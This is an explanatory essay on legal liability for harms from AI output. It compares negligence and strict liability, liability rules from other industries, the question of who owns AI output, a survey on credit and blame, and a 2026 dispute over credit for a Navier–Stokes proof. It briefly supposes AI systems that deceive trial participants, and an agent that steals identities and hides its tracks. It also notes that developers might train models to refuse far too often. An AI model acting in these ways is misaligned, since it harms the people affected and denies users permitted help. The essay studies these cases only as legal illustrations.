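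These results show the direction of an effect but not its size, because the units don't correspond to injuries or dollars. The model also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product and that regulators can measure safety and enforce the standard perfectly. It doesn't include damages or injured outsiders. Still, a weak negligence standard that applied only to app builders could tempt developers to take less care in much the same way. Making developers cover the remaining loss would reduce that temptation, because they would pay for some of the harm caused by their own savings.

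### Harm that no company could pay for

Developers of the most advanced models could cause far more harm than a $10 million leaflet error. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, but argues that liability after the fact is inadequate for these developers and in some respects perverse.

The inadequacy is the judgment-proof problem on a much larger scale. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of this table add up what each choice would cost the developer under strict liability and what it would cost society:

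| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to developer | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one because it can't lose more than $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two better programmes, since taking reasonable care could free it from all liability. The negligence rule also lets the developer's lawyers argue internally that more testing would protect the company from ruin.

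On these figures, the argument works for the advanced programme but not for the comprehensive one. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million for it and avoid the $60 million expected cost of the basic programme. If the court demanded the comprehensive programme, compliance would cost $200 million, so the developer would do better to be negligent. A negligence rule can therefore increase care, but it doesn't make a company account for losses it will never pay.

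The first perverse effect is that liability can discourage developers from testing their models. Looking for dangers creates evidence that a model can cause harm and that its developer knew about the risk, which could expose the developer to punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish). It would have less evidence to hand over in court if it didn't look. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because the companies that build the most advanced models have so much of the expertise needed to understand them. The leaflet maker's app builder faces the same problem on a smaller scale if it records how many wrong doses it finds.

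Liability can also encourage developers to publish a model's parameters, which is riskier than hosting the model themselves. When a criminal uses a hosted model to plan a cyberattack, the developer's logs may contain evidence of it. Once the parameters are public, victims may never be able to prove which model the criminal used. Under a negligence rule, a court could at least hold the choice to publish against the developer.

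A company that already expects a ruinous judgment has little more to lose, so it might rush out an even more dangerous model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan suggests some partial remedies, such as extra damages for developers that failed to investigate or disclose harm, and personal liability for directors who didn't hire independent evaluators before a catastrophe. The article concludes that governments also need rules that apply before harm occurs, with independent experts or officials checking that developers investigate and reduce their risks.

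### Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil is more optimistic about liability. He wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) in reply to an earlier article that Ramakrishnan co-wrote. Weil accepts that nobody can collect damages for an enormous catastrophe, and proposes charging developers for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

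Under this calculation, the developer pays for the full risk only if such systems reliably cause a small accident first. If only one dangerous system in ten caused one, the developer's expected payment would be $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Weil concedes that the scheme works badly if warning accidents are unlikely, or if the measures that prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones. Punitive damages on this scale would also give a developer a much stronger reason to conceal a small accident.

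The jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators must make a similar estimate, at least implicitly, and must do so earlier, before a failure has revealed something about the system's dangers.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how much a negligence court will examine. Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian with an SUV. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to ask whether AI companies followed established safety practices, not whether they should have built the system at all. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* uses the same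 argument to support treating advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that carries strict liability and includes blasting with dynamite.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts can find that carrying on an activity at all is negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. This answer is fairly convincing for the decision to release a model with a known danger, but less so for small increases in use, such as the leaflet worth only 10 cents more than its price, because no court is likely to examine those one by one.

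Their other main disagreement is about benefits that a developer isn't paid for. Weil would leave developers strictly liable and use grants, prizes or tax credits to reward those benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how a model handles a particular request. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medication doses might train its model to refuse far too often, and it would receive the subsidy either way. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also rejects strict liability for every harm that AI causes, though it calls the reasons for wanting such a rule understandable.

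Weil's more specific proposal is closer to the rule that worked in the $10 million example. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, applies when an AI system does something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. The developer would be liable if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Weil imagines a user who asks an agent to start a profitable online business, and the agent steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The user did nothing careless, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken, but under the bill they could still recover damages from the developer.

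Both scholars accept that ordinary damages can't deter harm larger than a company's assets. For such harm, the case for independent checks before release seems stronger than the case for punitive damages afterwards, because punitive damages depend on information that they would give developers even more reason to hide. When a developer can afford to pay for the harm, as with the wrong doses, its assets don't limit either rule, so the choice depends more on whether courts can judge care accurately and on how much the model benefits people in ways the developer isn't paid for.

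### What happened when liability changed in other industries

Nobody has yet measured how a change in liability affects the care AI companies take. The best available evidence comes from industries where the law changed for some people and not others.

The closest comparison for a judgment-proof app builder comes from pollution. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up after their subsidiaries. Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021) compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection from the ruling with subsidiaries whose parents did not. Toxic emissions from the first group rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they spent less on pollution control, not because they produced more.

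Companies also reorganise to avoid paying damages. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) studied hazardous industries in which workers could fall ill many years later. They estimated that efforts to escape liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A large software company could similarly put its medical products into a subsidiary with few assets.

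Making companies prove they can pay for harm they cause seems to help. Judson Boomhower (2019) examined a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post a bond or similar security. Small producers did less environmental damage afterwards, but they also produced less. Most large producers changed little. If app builders responded the same way, some small firms would become safer and others would close.

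Drivers are a weaker comparison because individuals' decisions are limited evidence of how a firm plans its testing. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared American states that adopted no-fault laws, which limit a driver's liability for accidents, with states that didn't, from 1970 to 1998. They estimated that the laws increased traffic deaths by about 6%, even though drivers already have a powerful reason to avoid crashes. A software company risks only money and reputation, so liability might matter more to it.

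Evidence from medicine is mixed. Active-duty members of the US armed forces can't sue over malpractice in military hospitals, while their relatives can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) used this difference to estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduced hospital spending on patients by about 5%, with no measurable effect on their health. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that hospital safety gradually worsened in five states that had capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2006, compared with states that hadn't. Doctors usually have insurance and face professional discipline, so these results don't transfer easily to an app builder with neither.

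Liability may also raise the price of products that save lives. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd (2007) estimated that laws limiting American lawsuits led to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding traffic deaths, between 1981 and 2000. One explanation is that cheaper medicines and safety equipment prevented more deaths than weaker deterrence caused. The estimate deserves caution because states that limit lawsuits may differ from others in many ways, but it is consistent with Ramakrishnan's concern about unpaid benefits.

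The most relevant warning for developers is the case of DuPont, which sold about five cents' worth of Teflon for each of a series of jaw implants that later failed. The implant maker went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont and other suppliers then withdrew their materials from the market for permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of medical implants fell by roughly a third compared with other medical devices. A developer that earned a few dollars from a medical product and faced unlimited liability for it might likewise prohibit medical uses. The comparison isn't exact, because DuPont sold an ordinary plastic, whereas the leaflet maker's AI developer supplies the model that generates the dose.

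These results support the prediction that companies take less care when they can avoid paying. They provide much less support for any particular estimate of how much more careful liability would make AI companies. They also come from injuries common enough to be counted, so they provide almost no evidence about catastrophes that have never occurred.

### Comparing the care each test produces

The table below compares the arrangements, control and benefit tests using the same $10 million example. It includes the pharmacists' $15,000 check and assumes that every party can pay. For the benefit test, it uses the shares from the earlier division of the leaflet's income, where the pharmacy received 97% of the revenue but only 25% of the profit. The app builder made 60% of the profit and the developer 5%.

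| How the test assigns the loss | Developer | App builder | User | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangements test, choosing the pharmacies | No care | No care | Checks | $915,000 |
| Benefit test, by revenue | No care | No care | Checks | $915,000 |
| Benefit test, by profit | No care | Takes care | No check | $700,000 |
| Control test, choosing one company | Only if chosen | Only if chosen | No check | $700,000 |
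| Control test, applied to each party, with the developer bearing the rest | Takes care | Takes care | Checks | $640,000 |

The arrangements test does badly because it places the loss on a party that can catch only one error in ten. If pharmacists could catch half the errors for the same $15,000, the total under that test would fall sharply, to $515,000. Having one of the companies take care as well would reduce it further, to $465,000.

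The benefit test gives the developer very little reason to take care. The developer's precaution prevents at most $500,000 of expected harm, and its 5% share of that is $25,000. A developer that gives its model away would have no reason to take care. The fine-tuner, which made 10% of the profit in the earlier division, would rarely have enough at stake to retest its medical model.

The control test comes closest to identifying the cheapest cost avoider, because a party that could have changed the output could often have prevented the harm. A fine-tuner would be responsible for the errors its training introduced, and an app builder for the checks it left out. But this works only if a court applies the test to each party separately, because if it looks for a single controller, usually only one company will take care.

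The control test also has a weakness, since a company can try to escape it by giving up control. A developer might publish its model's parameters instead of hosting the model, and an app builder might stop reading its error logs. To prevent this, a court could ask what the company was able to control when it made that choice, and whether giving up control was careless.

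## Why credit and blame go to different parties

AI companies' contracts often give the user both ownership of the output and responsibility for it, but the law frequently separates the two. In the United States, the leaflet's generated text may have no owner, yet the injured child's family can sue several companies and the pharmacy. Morally, too, a person who uses AI carelessly may deserve full blame for a bad text but little credit for a good one.

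### Ownership, "if any"

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individual users outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Between the user and OpenAI, the user owns the output as far as the law allows, and OpenAI assigns the user "all our right, title, and interest, if any". The user must also ensure that the output breaks no law, check its accuracy before using or sharing it, and use it at their own risk. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, users likewise own the output and are responsible for it, and OpenAI's *Business terms* give business customers ownership of all the output. Other developers had similar ownership terms in 2025. Anthropic transferred any rights it had in outputs to its consumers, and Google promised not to claim ownership of original content its services generated.

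The words "if any" limit the assignment to whatever rights OpenAI has. If the leaflet's text has no author under American law, the user receives no copyright. OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar output, and it does not assign that output to the first user. If OpenAI were the developer in the leaflet case, its customer would be the app builder, so the pharmacist's rights against the app builder would depend on the builder's own terms.

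OpenAI told the British government in February 2025 that it "does not claim copyright over generated outputs" and that removing section 9(3) would not directly affect it, according to its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025). Not claiming copyright probably costs the company little, because it earns money by selling access to its models, and customers might go elsewhere if it claimed their reports and pictures.

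In that submission, OpenAI took a narrower position on infringement than its terms suggest. It accepted that the government could require developers to take reasonable measures against infringing outputs, but wanted users who deliberately evaded a model's restrictions to be liable instead of developers acting in good faith. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *UK AI and copyright consultation* (2025) describes the position more broadly, saying that Google and OpenAI both largely wanted end users to be liable for infringing outputs. OpenAI's own wording gives no reason to blame the pharmacist for the copied drawing, because the pharmacist evaded no restrictions, but the broader version does. OpenAI made something like the broader argument in the GEMA case, and the Munich court rejected it.

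It is reasonable to expect people to check what they publish, but less reasonable to make users responsible for faults that only the companies could have found, when the copyright they get in return may not exist. Some businesses get better terms, since OpenAI indemnifies API customers against some infringement claims under its *Service terms* (2026).

### Full blame and partial credit

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) describe a moral imbalance. Under the traditional theories of responsibility they start from, a person can deserve blame for a bad result they didn't intend if they caused it through carelessness, but they deserve credit for a good result only if they put in some effort, showed some talent or made some sacrifice.

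Generative AI reduces the effort and skill needed to produce a good text, so the user earns less credit for it. But the user still has to take care before publishing, so the standard for blame doesn't change. Suppose the pharmacist types one line, skims the leaflet and prints it. The pharmacist deserves little credit if the leaflet is clear and accurate, even if it helps hundreds of parents, but is still to blame if the dose is wrong, because checking it was an obvious precaution.

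Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this to create "achievement gaps" at work, where AI produces useful results that no employee can claim as an achievement. An employee who used to write leaflets and now supervises software that writes them could face as much blame as before but have fewer chances to excel.

The argument is strongest for a user who does almost nothing. Checking also takes skill, and a pharmacist who spots a wrong dose in a fluent leaflet deserves credit for its accuracy, though not for its prose. A careful user may also deserve less blame. If the pharmacist had checked the dose against an official document with the same mistake, it would be hard to call them careless. Legal liability is separate, since a manufacturer can owe damages under strict liability without deserving blame.

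The argument also doesn't establish whether the credit the user loses should go to the developer, to the people whose work trained the model, or to nobody. In the British consultation, 3,465 people gave written answers to a question about how to interpret section 9(3) or related matters. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports that a common theme was that creators should share the rights or income from computer-generated works, particularly if their works had trained the model.

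### What people in four countries thought

For *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues surveyed people in the UK, the United States, China and Singapore between July and September 2023, and kept 1,802 responses. Each participant read one story about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Robin has either written the post without AI, generated it with a standard model such as ChatGPT, or generated it with a personalised model fine-tuned on Robin's own earlier writing. The post contains either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

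The table shows the differences in average ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, one that chance alone would rarely produce.

| Country | Participants | Credit: standard model compared with no AI | Credit: personalised compared with standard | Blame: standard model compared with no AI | Blame: personalised compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 448 | −18.5* | +14.3* | +11.4* | +1.8 |
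| United States | 463 | −24.7* | +17.6* | +5.5 | −2.7 |
| China | 603 | −11.8* | +5.1 | −3.1 | +5.3* |
| Singapore | 288 | No data | +17.6* | No data | +3.7 |

Singapore has no comparison with unaided writing because a programming error showed those participants information about AI before they gave their ratings.

The effects on credit were substantial, as measured by Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The loss of credit from using a standard model was 0.74 in the UK, 0.96 in the United States and 0.59 in China. The gain from personalisation was 0.58 in the UK, 0.68 in both the United States and Singapore, and only 0.26 in China. In the three countries where the comparison was made, Robin did not get significantly less credit for writing with a personalised model than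 for writing without AI.

The results for blame are less clear. British participants blamed Robin more for using either kind of model, a stronger imbalance than Porsdam Mann and colleagues had predicted. Among Americans, the 5.5-point increase in blame was not significant, but only about 77 of them read each version of the harmful story, too few to rule out a modest effect. Among Chinese participants, the difference in blame between the two models was no longer significant after Earp and colleagues adjusted for experience of AI and attitudes to technology.

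Even when Robin hadn't used AI, participants gave Robin more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one, so AI use doesn't explain the whole imbalance. That comparison is uncertain, though, because 70 points of blame may not mean the same as 70 points of credit.

Robin was careless in every version, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge a pharmacist who checked each dose. Earp and colleagues also didn't ask participants to divide the blame between Robin and the model's developer. They excluded nearly a third of the British and American participants, mostly for failing a question about how language models work. The results therefore come from people who understood a short explanation of the technology in 2023, and opinions may have changed since.

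Earp and colleagues suggest that personalisation might make it easier for users to claim authorship and copyright. One American participant, for example, said that with a standard model "there was little thought or skill that originated from Robin". But the US Copyright Office asks who determined the expression in the new text. A pharmacist who supplied years of old leaflets as training data would still own any passages the model repeated from them, but probably not the new sentences.

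### Should the owner answer for the output?

A law could remove the mismatch by making whoever owns an output liable for the harm it causes. A company could not then keep a valuable output while leaving the customer liable for mistakes in it. Owners would also have a reason to check outputs before publishing them.

Scientific journals already connect credit with responsibility. Guidelines from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors require authors to accept accountability for every aspect of the work. Porsdam Mann and colleagues explain that *Nature* and *Science* don't allow AI systems as authors because these systems can't accept that accountability. Journals can apply this rule because researchers agree to be authors before an article appears. By contrast, copyright arises automatically, so its owner may never have agreed to accept any responsibility.

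An owner may also have little power to prevent the harm. In Britain, the pharmacist might own the leaflet's text under section 9(3) but couldn't see the app builder's instructions or change the training data. OpenAI told the British government that developers can remove duplicates from training data, train models to refuse requests for copyrighted works, and block infringing outputs as the model generates them. An ordinary user can't take any of these precautions. For the same reason, making only the pharmacies liable worked badly in the earlier $10 million example.

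Making the copyright owner liable would also leave some harms with no one liable. If no one owns the leaflet's generated text in the United States, the child's family would have no one to sue over it. A pharmacist would own, and be liable for, any parts they rewrote, but could avoid liability by printing the first draft unread. Even if someone owned the leaflet, the copyright wouldn't cover the dose. In Britain, repealing section 9(3) could end copyright in computer-generated text and, under this rule, liability for overdoses too.

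A pharmacy could also easily transfer its copyright to a subsidiary with no assets. If creators received a share of the rights in outputs, as many respondents to the British consultation wanted, the illustrator might become partly liable for the wrong dose.

A weaker rule would work better. A company could become liable by claiming credit for a product, but could never escape liability by declining credit. Similarly, EU product law already makes a company that puts its name on someone else's product liable alongside the original manufacturer. Under the weaker rule, a developer that advertised its model as a reliable writer of medicine leaflets would be liable for wrong doses, even if its terms left ownership of the output to the user. Legislators would still need separate limits on contracts that make users pay for hidden faults.

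### Who gets credit for the Navier–Stokes solution?

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether smooth solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Buckmaster had put drafts of the work into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

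According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge reached their main results on 15 August by applying a smooth outside force to the related Euler equations. Hardly anyone else was using this approach, so he became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof also used a smooth force. He says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the Codex sessions and got no answer. He also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, pushed to remove Alpöge as an author. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and has called for an independent investigation.

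OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a different account. The company started its effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It says that neither its researchers nor its AI agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

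The terms of use can't settle this dispute. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default and that individual ChatGPT users can opt out. But Live Science could not establish which kind of account Buckmaster had. Even if he owned every draft, copyright would protect his wording, not his mathematical method. OpenAI also holds most of the evidence about what its model learned from.

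Some of the credit belongs to people on neither team. Both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, and the mathematician Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called those two the heroes of the story, according to Quanta Magazine. The European Mathematical Society (2026) also stressed that the solution "does not come out of a vacuum". But if OpenAI's proof had contained a mistake, hardly anyone would have blamed Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.
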